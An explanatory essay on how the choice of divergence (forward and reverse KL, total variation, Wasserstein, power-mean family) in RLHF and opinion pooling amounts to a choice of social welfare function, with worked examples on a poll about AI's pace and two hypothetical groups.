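# Choosing a Divergence Measure in AI Alignment as a Choice of Social Welfare Function

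## What a divergence is and where AI training uses one

A divergence is a number that measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. Statisticians have dozens of divergences, and AI developers use them at several stages of building a language model, from merging people's conflicting opinions into one target to scoring the finished model against survey data. Divergences differ in how heavily they penalize different mismatches. When the distributions describe what people want, and people want different things, choosing a divergence comes close to choosing a social welfare function, a rule that turns the welfare of many people into one ranking of outcomes.

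In a September 2026 poll of American adults, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76% said development was too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

Suppose a user asks a language model the same question. The model could give the majority's answer every time. It could answer proportionally, giving each answer as often as the population favours it, so that about 8 users in 100 hear "too slow". Or it could give the answer that isn't very far from anyone's view, which is presumably "about right", although only a quarter of the public holds it. The model will do one of these things, or some mixture of them, even if its developer never thinks about the choice.

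### Measuring the gap between two distributions

A probability distribution over answers is a list of shares that add up to one. The poll's distribution, rounded, is (0.65, 0.27, 0.08). A language model also has a distribution, because it picks its words partly at random and can give different answers to the same question. Researchers estimate it by asking the question repeatedly. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (*Beyond Marginal Distributions*, 2026) asked each of their models 193 questions from the World Values Survey, 500 times per question, and counted the replies.

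Write p(y) for the share of people who give answer y, and q(y) for the share of the model's replies that do. The divergence that AI developers use most is the one Kullback and Leibler defined in 1951, KL for short. It has two directions:

Forward KL = KL(target || model) = Σ p(y) ln[p(y) / q(y)]

Reverse KL = KL(model || target) = Σ q(y) ln[q(y) / p(y)]

Both sums run over all the answers. Forward KL weights each answer by how often people give it, so it is large when the model assigns almost no probability to something people do say. Reverse KL weights each answer by how often the model gives it, so it is large when the model produces something people almost never say.

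Forward and reverse KL can differ greatly. A model that always answers "too fast" is an extreme case of mode collapse (the concentration of output on one or a few answers when several are acceptable). Its forward KL from the poll is infinite, because it never gives the two answers that together about a third of the public holds. Its reverse KL is only ln(1/0.65), or 0.43, because answers the model never gives add nothing to the sum. A second model that follows the poll nine times in ten and otherwise gives an answer that no respondent chose has a forward KL of only 0.11 but an infinite reverse KL. This is why forward KL is called "mode covering" and reverse KL "mode seeking", terms that Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The distinction matters most for tail answers, those that only a small share of the population gives, such as "too slow" here.

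Total variation is simpler:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|

This is the share of probability that must move to make the two distributions equal. It runs from 0 to 1 and is large when the two put their probability on different answers. The model that always says "too fast" scores 0.35.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their midpoint, m = ½(p + q), and averages the results:

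JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p || m) + ½ KL(q || m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is large when a single answer is enough to tell which of the two distributions it came from. Swapping p and q does not change it. The midpoint gives every answer at least half the probability that either distribution gives it, so the ratio inside each logarithm never exceeds 2 and the divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, as *On a generalization of the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2019) shows.

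None of these measures takes account of the fact that "about right" lies between "too fast" and "too slow". Wasserstein distance does. It is the least cost of turning one distribution into the other, where moving probability costs more the further it has to go:

W1(p, q) = the smallest possible total of (probability moved × distance moved)

The Wasserstein distance is large when probability has to move between answers that are far apart. For ordered answers one step apart, a shortcut is to find the share of each distribution at or below each answer except the last, then add up the absolute differences between the two distributions' shares. Gibbs and Su (2002) state the general form in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*. A variant, W2, uses squared distances and takes a square root at the end, so a few long moves count more than many short ones.

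Apart from Wasserstein, all of the above belong to one family, the f-divergences:

D_f(p, q) = Σ q(y) f(p(y) / q(y))

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Setting f(u) = u ln u gives KL(p || q), f(u) = −ln u gives KL(q || p), and f(u) = ½|u − 1| gives total variation. Setting f(u) = (u − 1)² gives chi-squared, Σ (p(y) − q(y))² / q(y), which is large when q is tiny at an answer where p is not. An f-divergence compares p and q only through their probability ratio at each answer, so relabeling the answers the same way in both distributions doesn't change it, though it usually changes Wasserstein distance.

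All these measures equal zero exactly when the two distributions match. So if there were one target and the model could reach it, the choice of divergence would not affect where the model ends up. The choice matters when the model can't match perfectly, either because training also pushes it toward something else or because there are several targets, as when people disagree. If two groups answer differently, no distribution can be at distance zero from both, and the choice of divergence determines which compromise counts as least bad.

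### How human feedback trains a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a language model on people's preferences. It starts from a model that can already follow instructions. Developers keep a frozen copy of that model, called the reference policy, and train another copy, called the policy. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for a model viewed as a distribution over answers. The process has three steps.

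The first step is to collect comparisons. The model writes two answers to a prompt, and a person picks the better one. Lambert reports that this covered about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that established the early training method.

Next, the developer trains a reward model, which assigns every answer a score r(y). The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance that a person prefers one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference in rewards:

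P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y₂) − r(y₁)))

The developer adjusts the scores until the choices people made are as likely as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well. This causes a problem for one of the welfare functions below.

Finally, the developer trains the policy to earn a high reward without moving too far from the reference policy, by maximizing

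average reward − β × KL(policy || reference)

A large penalty strength β holds the policy close to its starting point, and a small β lets the reward dominate. There are too many possible answers to a prompt to sum over, so the training program samples answers from the policy and subtracts β × (ln policy(y) − ln reference(y)) from the reward of each answer y.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The first is that the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and a policy that moves far from them will find answers that score well for bad reasons. The second is that the penalty preserves variety and prevents mode collapse. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) argues instead that this penalty is mode seeking and so tends to reduce variety. Both can be right if the penalty preserves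 more variety than no penalty would but less than some other penalty might. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use it as of 2026.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference policy. It has the same objective as RLHF, so the reverse KL penalty is built into its loss.

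### A warning about "forward" and "reverse"

Authors use "forward" and "reverse" inconsistently. In *On a generalization of the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, "reverse KL" means only that the two arguments have changed places, so the direction depends on which distribution came first. The function f paired with each name also varies. Wang and colleagues list u log u under reverse KL because they put the policy first, while Gibbs and Su list the same function under relative entropy, an older name for KL. *Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence* (2025) pairs KL with −log u, which Wang and colleagues list under forward KL. Each choice is correct under its author's conventions, but copying a function from one paper into another paper's formula may give the opposite divergence.

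From here on, forward KL means KL(target || model) and reverse KL means KL(model || target). In a training penalty, the reference policy takes the place of the target. The standard RLHF penalty, KL(policy || reference), is therefore reverse KL, and KL(reference || policy) is forward KL.

Other measures need similar care. Gibbs and Su note that authors differ on the order of the arguments in chi-squared, and that some define total variation as twice the quantity given above. The same total variation may therefore be reported as 0.5 in one paper and 1.0 in another.

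### Where a divergence enters

A developer or auditor meets a choice of divergence at five points, roughly in this order.

1. Pooling opinions. To get one target out of several groups' distributions, a developer can pick the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of divergences from all of them. The result depends on the divergence (one direction of KL gives an average, the other a normalized product).

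2. Fitting the reward. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the first of two answers and the reward model predicts 50%. The loss that the developer minimizes is then, up to a constant, the forward KL between the 60/40 split and the 50/50 prediction. Few developers think of this as choosing a divergence, as it comes with the ordinary method of maximum likelihood.

3. Penalizing change. This is the KL term in the RLHF objective, where reverse KL is the default.

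4. Guarding against the worst case. The annotators may not resemble the eventual users. A cautious developer can train for the least favourable population within some divergence of the observed one, and the choice of divergence then decides which populations count as near.

5. Scoring the result. An auditor compares the model's answers with survey data, question by question, and averages the distances. Williams and colleagues list Jensen-Shannon, Wasserstein and KL among the measures in use.

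Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, treat the reward model from the second point as a voting rule. Both turn many people's preferences into one verdict, but the analogy is loose in places. In an election, voters can rank a few fixed candidates, whereas each annotator sees only a small fraction of the possible answers and the reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared. Dai and Fleisig split the task into generalizing from known preferences to new answers and combining conflicting preferences, and they find that RLHF researchers have worked almost exclusively on the first. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, make the related point that pooling everyone's comparisons already involves a normative decision, because the statistical procedure that fits the reward also determines how conflicting preferences combine.

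### Four welfare functions

Welfare economics has explicit rules for the same job. Write u₁, u₂ and so on for the welfare of each group, measured on a common scale. Three rules recur in the alignment literature:

- The utilitarian sum, u₁ + u₂ + …, ranks outcomes by total (or average) welfare.
- The Nash product, u₁ × u₂ × …, also rises with everyone's welfare, but falls to zero if anyone's does.
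- The max-min rule, also called egalitarian, looks only at the smallest of the numbers and picks the outcome that makes it as large as possible.

The three can easily disagree. In this invented case each rule picks a different option:

| Option | Group 1's welfare | Group 2's welfare | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | **11** | 10 | 1 |
| Y | 6 | 3 | 9 | **18** | 3 |
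| Z | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | **4** |

The fourth function, the isoelastic family, joins them on one dial:

W_α = [average of uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

The parameter α measures aversion to inequality. At α = 0 the formula is the plain average, which ranks outcomes as the utilitarian sum does. As α approaches 1 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks them as the Nash product does, and as α grows without limit it becomes the minimum. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) use this numbering in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. Zhong and colleagues number the family the other way round, so that 1 is utilitarian, 0 is Nash and minus infinity is max-min. Subtracting either number from 1 gives the other.

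The Nash product can favor a different option when the same constant is added to every welfare figure. Adding 10 to each figure in the table changes the products to 220, 208 and 196, so the rule now selects X instead of Y, while the selections under the sum and the minimum don't change. This is a problem because comparisons between answers reveal only differences in reward, so the data don't determine where zero lies. Zhong and colleagues deal with this by adding a fixed constant to every reward, and acknowledge that a different constant may lead to a different best policy.

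Whether to weight groups by size is a separate decision. With either the sum or the product, a group that makes up 70% of the population can get more weight than one that makes up 30%, or both can get the same weight. Zhong and colleagues weight all parties equally and call this a normative choice. The plain max-min rule ignores group size.

The choice of welfare function may matter less in practice than in theory. Bakker and colleagues had a language model draft statements that a small group of people with differing views might all accept, predicted how much each person would agree with each draft, and used a welfare function to select the winner. Changing the function made no reliable difference to either the average or the lowest rating that participants gave. However, the function chose among only sixteen drafts from a single model, and these drafts may have been too similar for the choice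 of function to affect the ratings.

### Two groups and three answers

The poll on AI is a mild case, since most people in both parties chose the same answer. A sharper split shows more clearly what each divergence does. Take a question with three ordered answers, low, middle and high, and a population of two groups:

| Group | Share of population | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
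| B | 30% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

B's dominant answer is almost absent from A, and A's dominant answer is nearly as rare in B. The total variation between the groups is half of 0.85 + 0.07 + 0.78, or 0.85, so 85% of the probability has to move to turn one group's answers into the other's.

For Wasserstein distance (W1), each step along the scale counts as 1. The share of A at or below "low" is 0.90, against 0.05 for B, a difference of 0.85. At or below "middle", the shares are 0.98 and 0.20, a difference of 0.78. W1 is the sum of these differences, 1.63, which is close to the maximum of 2 because most of the probability has to move all the way from "low" to "high".

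If we swap B's last two figures, so that 80% of the group wants the middle answer and 15% the high one, most people would say that B has moved a good deal closer to A. W1 reflects this by falling to 0.98, but total variation is still exactly 0.85.

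## Deciding whether closeness to people's opinions is the right measure of their welfare

Group B mostly wants the answer "high", and a model that nearly always answers "low" is far from B on every measure above. But B's members are not necessarily worse off as a result. A divergence can measure welfare only if people do better the more closely the model's answers resemble their own. A developer should decide whether to believe that before comparing divergences.

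Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, put the idea formally. They ask each person for a probability distribution over the possible answers, which shows how much the person likes each one. If person i's distribution is pᵢ and the model's is q, then

welfare of person i = −D(pᵢ, q)

total welfare = −Σ D(pᵢ, q)

where D is a divergence such as KL and the sum runs over people. The model that minimizes total divergence therefore maximizes total welfare. (Park and colleagues also charge people a fee that discourages them from exaggerating, but the fee isn't part of this definition.) The result holds by definition, so it gives no evidence that people are in fact better off with a model that resembles them.

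### What the divergence changes

This formula adds people's losses in a utilitarian sum, whichever divergence the developer picks. The divergence determines how fast each person's loss grows as the model moves away from their opinions.

To see this, treat group B as one person with the group's distribution, and let the model draw some of its answers from A's distribution and the rest from B's. B's loss is then:

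| Share of answers drawn from A | Total variation | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| 75% | 0.64 | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| 100% | 0.85 | 2.90 | 2.48 |

Under total variation, every step away from B adds the same loss. Under forward KL, the last step adds twelve times as much as the first, because the answer that 80% of B wants has almost vanished by then. Under reverse KL, the last step adds four times as much as the first.

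This is enough to change which model comes out best, even under the same utilitarian sum with the same weights. Suppose groups A and B are weighted 70/30, and one model copies A while another draws 70% of its answers from A and 30% from B. The copy has the lower weighted loss by total variation, at 0.26 against 0.36 for the blend, but the blend has the lower loss by forward KL, at 0.42 against 0.87.

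Strictly speaking, a divergence is a choice of individual welfare function inside a fixed sum. It becomes a choice of social welfare function only if you already have another measure of welfare in mind. Suppose you think that people's welfare falls in proportion to total variation. You would then see a developer who minimizes forward KL as averse to inequality, because large losses count more than proportionally (much as they do in the isoelastic family when α is above zero). If you think instead that forward KL tracks how people actually fare, the same developer is a plain utilitarian. The model is identical in both cases, and you can't tell from opinion data which description is right. The max-min rule is different because it replaces the sum with the largest single loss.

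An and Du (2026) argue more broadly, in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, that "loss functions act as implicit aggregation rules" in auctions, in voting rules that neural networks learn from data, and in AI alignment. For alignment, they match common training losses to the voting rules they resemble. The Bradley-Terry loss, for instance, behaves much like the Borda count, while some newer losses approximate rules that favor whichever answer wins head-to-head majority votes. Nearly all of these losses use comparisons between pairs of answers. KL appears only as part of the RLHF objective behind DPO, and An and Du don't compare divergences. Their review supports the general idea that a loss embodies a view about whose preferences count, but it doesn't help a developer choose between forward KL and total variation.

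### What the reading takes for granted

Adding up divergences assumes that people want a model that resembles them, and also that a loss of 0.5 is equally bad for everyone. The second assumption can fail even though divergences have a natural zero (an exact match) and the same unit for everyone, because that unit measures distance rather than harm. If two people hold the same opinion but one cares much more about the question, the same divergence may harm that person more.

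*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows how much can go wrong when data omit the intensity of preferences. In its example, a majority mildly prefers one option and a minority strongly dislikes it. Suppose 70% of users gain 1 unit of utility from the option and 30% lose 10. The average utility is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3, so a utilitarian would reject the option. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, users choose it about 51% of the time, so a standard reward model scores it slightly above the alternative. Making the minority's loss a hundred times larger wouldn't change this. A person can't reject an option more than 100% of the time, so beyond a certain point stronger feelings hardly affect the choices.

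Aouad and colleagues also show that when the differences between the answers in each pair follow a normal distribution, the fitted reward is proportional to an average of users' preferences, weighted by the typical variance of each user's choices. Users who waver therefore get the largest weights, while users who always know what they want get almost none. Survey shares have a milder version of this problem, since a respondent with strong feelings counts the same as everyone else.

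The welfare reading also assumes that variation in the data comes from disagreement, not error. Reward modeling usually assumes the opposite. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes how reward modeling treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting judgments as noisy readings of one shared truth, an approach that has worked well on tasks where people largely agree. Aouad and colleagues allow for both sources. In their model, a user's utility for an answer has a stable part that differs from user to user and a random part that varies from one answer to the next.

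A developer who takes every response at face value can err in the other direction. Even if the 5% of group B who chose "low" misread the question, forward KL would still penalize the model heavily for leaving their answer out.

The same data can also come from very different populations. Suppose people split evenly between two answers. They may all be undecided, so that each person's own distribution is (0.5, 0.5) and a model that answers half and half suits everyone perfectly. Or half may be firmly on each side, so that the same model has a total variation of 0.5 from each person. As Halpern and colleagues explain, one comparison per annotator can't distinguish these cases, but two can under mild conditions. An auditor with survey data could similarly ask some respondents the same question twice and see how many change their answer.

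### What Harsanyi's theorem supports

Economists often justify adding up utilities with a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Aouad and colleagues, who rely on it, give three conditions:

- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, which means that the person ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- Society's preferences satisfy the same axioms and treat everyone symmetrically.
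- If individuals are indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

Social welfare must then be the sum of individual utilities, up to a change of zero and unit.

This is a reason to add utilities instead of multiplying them or looking only at the smallest, but it doesn't make negative divergence a utility. In fact, negative divergence conflicts with expected utility. A model's output distribution is a lottery over answers. A person who ranks lotteries by expected utility values it at Σ q(y) uᵢ(y), and so never prefers a mixture of answers to the best answer in it. But someone whose own distribution is A's, (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), and whose welfare is negative divergence, prefers a model with exactly that distribution to one that always says "low".

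If everyone does rank answers by expected utility, applying Harsanyi's theorem directly leads to mode collapse, because the sum of their utilities is highest when the model always gives the answer with the highest average utility (or mixes answers tied for first place).

One way around this is to treat the model's whole distribution as the outcome and apply the axioms to gambles between models. That makes sense if people care about how a model answers the public at large. This approach also makes the choice of divergence testable, at least in principle. Researchers could offer a member of B a choice between a model that draws half its answers from each group and a coin toss between a pure B model and a pure A model. Under total variation, the expected loss is 0.43 either way. Under forward KL, it is 0.46 for the blend and 1.45 for the toss, so the person should choose the blend. Choices like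 these would show which divergence, if any, matches people's utilities.

Two gaps would remain. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that their utilities concern fixed outcomes, whereas the theorem concerns lotteries. The second gap is that multiplying one person's utilities by ten changes the sum without changing that person's preferences, so someone still has to put everyone's utilities on a common scale.

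### Facts, good answers and personalization

Some people believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A model that said so as often as they do would be closer to their opinions but would serve them worse. One could treat closeness to people's opinions as a measure of welfare only for questions of value, and score factual answers against the evidence. Forward KL still works for factual answers, but there it measures accuracy rather than welfare. However, many questions are partly factual. Whether AI is developing too fast depends on both what AI will do and how much risk a person will accept, so people can disagree about how to sort questions into factual and contested ones.

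Even on questions of value, a person may want a good answer more than a representative one. For reverse KL, we can say exactly how these two aims differ. Park and colleagues link opinions to rewards through the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two answers and makes pᵢ(y) proportional to exp(rᵢ(y)). It follows that rᵢ(y) equals ln pᵢ(y) plus a constant, and substituting this into the definition of reverse KL gives

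−KL(q || pᵢ) = average reward to person i + entropy of q + constant

Entropy, −Σ q(y) ln q(y), is higher the more evenly the model spreads its answers. Closeness to a person is therefore the reward that person gets plus a bonus for variety. Suppose someone has A's distribution and the constant is zero. A model that always answers "low" gives that person an average reward of −0.11, while a model that copies the person's distribution gives −0.38. The copy is still closer by reverse KL because its entropy bonus is 0.38 and the other model's is zero.

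This bonus has no clear purpose when a user asks once and wants help. It is easier to defend when millions of people ask the same model the same question, because the model's distribution then affects which views the public hears. For a developer, the case for the bonus therefore depends on whether the product addresses one user at a time or a whole public.

Personalization might remove the need for a compromise. If the model were given each user's group, it could answer A's members with A's distribution and B's with B's, and both groups' divergences would be zero. Park and colleagues develop two methods. In the first, the developer uses everyone's data to learn a shared representation of answers and a short list of weights for each user. A new user then has to supply only enough comparisons to estimate their own weights. In the second, the developer sorts users into clusters and trains a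 model for each. More clusters mean a better fit for each member but less data per cluster.

I would expect this to solve part of the problem at most.

Halpern and colleagues warn that personalization can narrow what users read and reinforce the views they already hold. An and Du list protecting minority values without personalizing too far, or exposing the models built for particular subgroups to targeted manipulation, as an open problem. Personalization is also not always possible, because some outputs, such as a policy on which requests the model refuses, have to be the same for everyone, and a model often has no information about a new user.

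### Keeping the weights out of training

A developer who accepts closeness to people's opinions as the measure of their welfare may still do better to leave the groups' weights out of the model. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) examines when to build preferences into training and when to apply them afterwards. In its main setting, a model estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome and someone acts on the estimate.

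Suppose a filter estimates the probability that a reply is harmful. If letting a harmful reply through is four times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the best policy is to block any reply whose probability of harm exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The developer can either train the filter to output calibrated probabilities and apply the 20% cutoff later, or weight missed harmful replies four times as heavily as blocked harmless ones during training.

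With unlimited learning capacity, the two methods lead to the same decisions. But real training also penalizes complexity, so the weights affect which distinctions the filter learns. If honest training separates replies with a 10% risk from replies with a 60% risk, but weighted training gives them all nearly the same score, a cutoff chosen after weighted training can't separate them.

Gans proves that honest probabilities are at least as good for every later use as probabilities from training with preferences built in. People can adapt their actions to what they believe, so the value of a belief is a convex function of the probability, and beliefs that spread further around the same average are worth at least as much. Under his assumptions, building preferences into training pulls the beliefs toward their average, so it cannot raise their value.

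The second step is the weaker one. It requires that built-in preferences reduce the benefit of learning finer distinctions, and Gans shows that this can fail for weighted losses like the filter's, depending on how the developer scales the weights. The result also assumes that users can act on probabilities without effort. Gans cites Agarwal and colleagues (2023), who found that many radiologists overrode confident, well-calibrated AI predictions with less accurate judgments. If using the richer information takes more attention than it is worth, building in the preferences is better.

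The theorem doesn't cover opinion pooling, but pooling raises the same worry about lost information. A model that learns only the 70/30 blend of A and B gives "low" 64.5% of the time, "middle" 10.1% and "high" 25.4%. Countless pairs of groups would produce the same blend, so nobody can use it to recover A and B or to work out the result of equal weights. A developer who keeps the two distributions separate can change the weights at any time. Gans reaches a similar view of RLHF for different reasons, arguing that it helps when the objective is stable and the reward accurate but reduces flexibility when objectives vary. Even with separate distributions, someone has to choose the weights when the model is in use, and most users will probably keep the default.

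### What to settle first

In an election, the law determines before anyone votes who may vote, how much each vote counts and who the candidates are. RLHF has no such rules. Dai and Fleisig note that the evaluators may not represent the population, that developers often pick the prompts by hand, and that nothing guarantees which evaluators judge which answers. Halpern and colleagues add that the reward model is only an intermediate step. Users interact with the policy trained on it, which may treat people unfairly even if the reward model treats them fairly.

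The developer has to decide whose opinions to count. Paid annotators are the easiest people to ask, but the model's users may differ from them, and some of the people its answers affect may never use it.

Under forward KL, the best compromise is the weighted average of the groups' distributions. If A and B are weighted by size, the model outputs "high" 25% of the time, and if they are weighted equally, 41% of the time. Equal weighting also makes the result depend on how people are divided into groups, because splitting A into two groups would double its weight relative to B's.

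Whether we count groups or individuals can matter just as much. With total variation and 70/30 weights, the best model copies A and answers "low" 90% of the time. If we instead count each respondent separately, using the single answer they gave, a person's loss is one minus the probability that the model gives that answer, and the total loss is lowest when the model always answers "low". Forward KL gives the 70/30 blend either way.

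Finally, the developer has to decide which questions to treat this way. Closeness to opinion is most plausible as a measure of welfare when a question has no correct answer and the model is addressing a whole public. It is much less plausible when a user asks a factual question, such as what the capital of Australia is.

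## Merging different groups' answers into one target

Once a developer has decided whose opinions count, and on which questions, there are still several distributions to work from, and training needs a single target. A pooling rule merges them, and each divergence D implies one: choose the distribution q with the smallest weighted sum

w₁ D(p₁, q) + w₂ D(p₂, q) + …

where pᵢ is group i's distribution and the weights wᵢ add up to one. Different divergences lead to very different targets. With A weighted at 0.7 and B at 0.3, the target can be a model that says "low" nine times in ten, or one that mostly says "middle", which few people in either group would say.

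### Forward KL and the linear pool

Write p̄ for the weighted average of the groups' distributions, so that p̄(y) = Σ wᵢ pᵢ(y). The weighted sum of forward KLs then splits in two:

Σ wᵢ KL(pᵢ || q) = Σ wᵢ KL(pᵢ || p̄) + KL(p̄ || q)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model. The second is zero only when q equals p̄, so the best compromise is the weighted average, which statisticians call the linear pool. For A and B, this is the 70/30 blend, (0.645, 0.101, 0.254).

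A model could produce this target by choosing group A with probability 0.7 or group B with probability 0.3 each time someone asks, then drawing an answer from that group's distribution. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) describes the linear pool as a random dictatorship for this reason. Each group's chance of being chosen equals its weight, however much the other group dislikes the resulting answer.

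The linear pool also maximises the Nash product if each person has one favourite answer and their welfare is the probability that the model gives it. The forward KL from a person whose favourite is y to the model is then −ln q(y). Summed over everyone, this is minus the logarithm of the Nash product, so minimising total forward KL maximises the Nash product. The resulting model is proportional because it averages everyone's favourites, so each answer's probability is the share of people who favour it.

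The welfare functions select different models for the poll on AI. If each respondent's welfare is the probability that the model gives their answer, the utilitarian sum selects a model that always says "too fast", while the Nash product selects one that matches the poll. The max-min rule selects a model that gives each answer a third of the time, although only 8% of people chose "too slow". *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (2026) adds a tie-break to this rule in favour of the second worst-off person, then the third, and so on. The Nash product depends on where zero welfare is set, but this is less of a problem here than it is with rewards, because zero clearly means that the model never gives that person's answer.

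Economists reached the same rule in a different way. *Fair mixing* (2017) examines lotteries over outcomes that each person either likes or dislikes, and defines the Nash rule as choosing the lottery with the largest sum of log utilities. The Nash rule passes the paper's proposed fairness test, which says that if all members of a group like the same outcome, their average welfare should be at least the group's share of the population. *Funding Public Projects* (2020) applies the rule to donors, multiplying each donor's log utility by their contribution, much as a developer might weight groups by size.

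The equivalence with forward KL no longer holds when people like more than one answer. Suppose one person is equally happy with "low" and "middle", and another with "middle" and "high". If each splits their distribution evenly between the two answers they like, the linear pool is (0.25, 0.50, 0.25), and each person hears an answer they dislike a quarter of the time. Under the Nash rule, the model would always say "middle", which both of them like.

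### Reverse KL and the logarithmic pool

For reverse KL, the geometric mean takes the place of the average. Let

g(y) = p₁(y)^w₁ × p₂(y)^w₂ × … / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the weighted sum gives

Σ wᵢ KL(q || pᵢ) = KL(q || g) − ln Z

Z doesn't depend on the model, so the minimum is at q = g, which is called the logarithmic or geometric pool. For A and B, the products before rescaling are 0.378 for "low", 0.097 for "middle" and 0.060 for "high". Dividing by their sum, 0.535, gives about (0.71, 0.18, 0.11).

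The logarithmic pool gives "middle" a share of 18%, although A gives that answer only 8% of the time and B only 15%. A linear pool would put the share between 8% and 15%, because it averages the two. The logarithmic pool favours answers that no group strongly avoids, and "low" and "high" are each rare in one of the groups.

The logarithmic pool also lets any group with a positive weight veto an answer. If such a group never gives a particular answer, one factor in the product is zero, so the pool assigns that answer zero probability. Suppose nobody in B says "low", so that B's distribution becomes (0, 0.20, 0.80). The logarithmic pool is then about (0, 0.64, 0.36). It excludes "low", which nine in ten members of A want, because the 30% of the population in B never give that answer. The linear pool would still assign "low" a probability of 63%.

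A majority can use the veto too, and a group's share for an answer doesn't have to be zero to have nearly the same effect. If A's share of "high" fell from 2% to 0.02%, with the difference going to "low", the share of "high" in the logarithmic pool would fall from 11% to 0.5%. In the linear pool, it would fall only from 25.4% to 24.0%. Tiny shares are hard to estimate from a survey, so a developer who uses the logarithmic pool depends heavily on the least reliable numbers in the data.

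Developers can end up with either pool without having chosen a divergence. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023) derives both for a setting in which advertisers bid for influence over a model's text, so that the weights are bids. The derivation starts from how each party would train its own model:

- If each party has a dataset of example answers, and the developer trains one model on all the data, weighted by the bids, the result is the linear pool of the models that the parties would have trained separately.
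- If each party has its own reward function, and the developer runs RLHF once on the weighted average of the rewards, the result is the logarithmic pool.

The second result follows from the reverse KL penalty in RLHF. The policy that maximizes the objective gives each answer y a probability proportional to reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Averaging the rewards averages the exponents, which amounts to taking a geometric mean of the policies. So a developer who mixes two groups' example answers in one dataset will tend to get a proportional model. If the developer averages the groups' reward models instead, either group can nearly veto an answer.

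The paper also shows that, under the logarithmic pool, giving a party more weight can move an answer's share further from what that party wants. Suppose two parties have distributions (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). Both want the first answer half the time, but with equal weights the pool gives it 5/9 of the time. If the first party had no weight, the pool would match the second party's distribution and give the first answer half the time. Bidding for influence therefore makes the outcome worse for the first party on that answer. Under the linear pool, more weight never moves any answer's share away from what the party wants.

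Lee and colleagues defend the logarithmic pool because everyone can gain from it. They model a neural network as a coalition of smaller agents, each with its own distribution, and measure an agent's welfare by the average of ln pᵢ(y) over the answers the coalition gives. They prove that a logarithmic pool can leave every member better off than it would be alone when there are at least three possible answers. This is impossible under a linear pool or with only two answers.

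For example, take two agents with distributions (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) and (0.90, 0.01, 0.09). Their equally weighted logarithmic pool is about (0.94, 0.03, 0.03), and each agent's welfare rises from −0.36 to −0.32. This gain depends on measuring welfare as average reward, without reverse KL's bonus for variety. On that measure, an agent gains whenever the pool gives its favourite answer often enough, even if that is more often than the agent would give it. If welfare instead measured how closely the model matched each agent's distribution, neither agent could gain from pooling, because acting alone is already a perfect match. For A and B, the logarithmic pool makes both groups worse off even on the measure that Lee and colleagues use.

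### A family that joins the two pools

The arithmetic and geometric means both belong to the family of power means, and Park and colleagues use that family to pool opinions. With weights added, their rule is

q(y) proportional to [Σ wᵢ pᵢ(y)^α]^(1/α)

This α is different from the inequality-aversion parameter of the isoelastic family. Setting α = 1 gives the linear pool, and letting α approach 0 gives the logarithmic pool. As α falls towards minus infinity, the rule takes the smallest share any group gives each answer and rescales the results.

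Each member of the family minimizes the weighted sum of a matching divergence:

D_α(p, q) = [1 − Σ p(y)^α q(y)^(1−α)] / [α(1 − α)]

Setting the derivative of the weighted sum to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to one, shows that Σ wᵢ (pᵢ(y)/q(y))^α must be the same for every answer at the minimum. Solving for q(y) gives the power mean. D_α approaches KL(p || q) as α approaches 1 and KL(q || p) as α approaches 0, and at α = 2 it is half the chi-squared divergence.

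| α | Divergence | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Chi-squared | 0.581 | 0.082 | 0.338 |
| 1 | Forward KL | 0.645 | 0.101 | 0.254 |
| 0 | Reverse KL | 0.707 | 0.180 | 0.113 |
| −1 | Chi-squared with p and q swapped | 0.549 | 0.346 | 0.105 |
| −∞ | (limit) | 0.333 | 0.533 | 0.133 |

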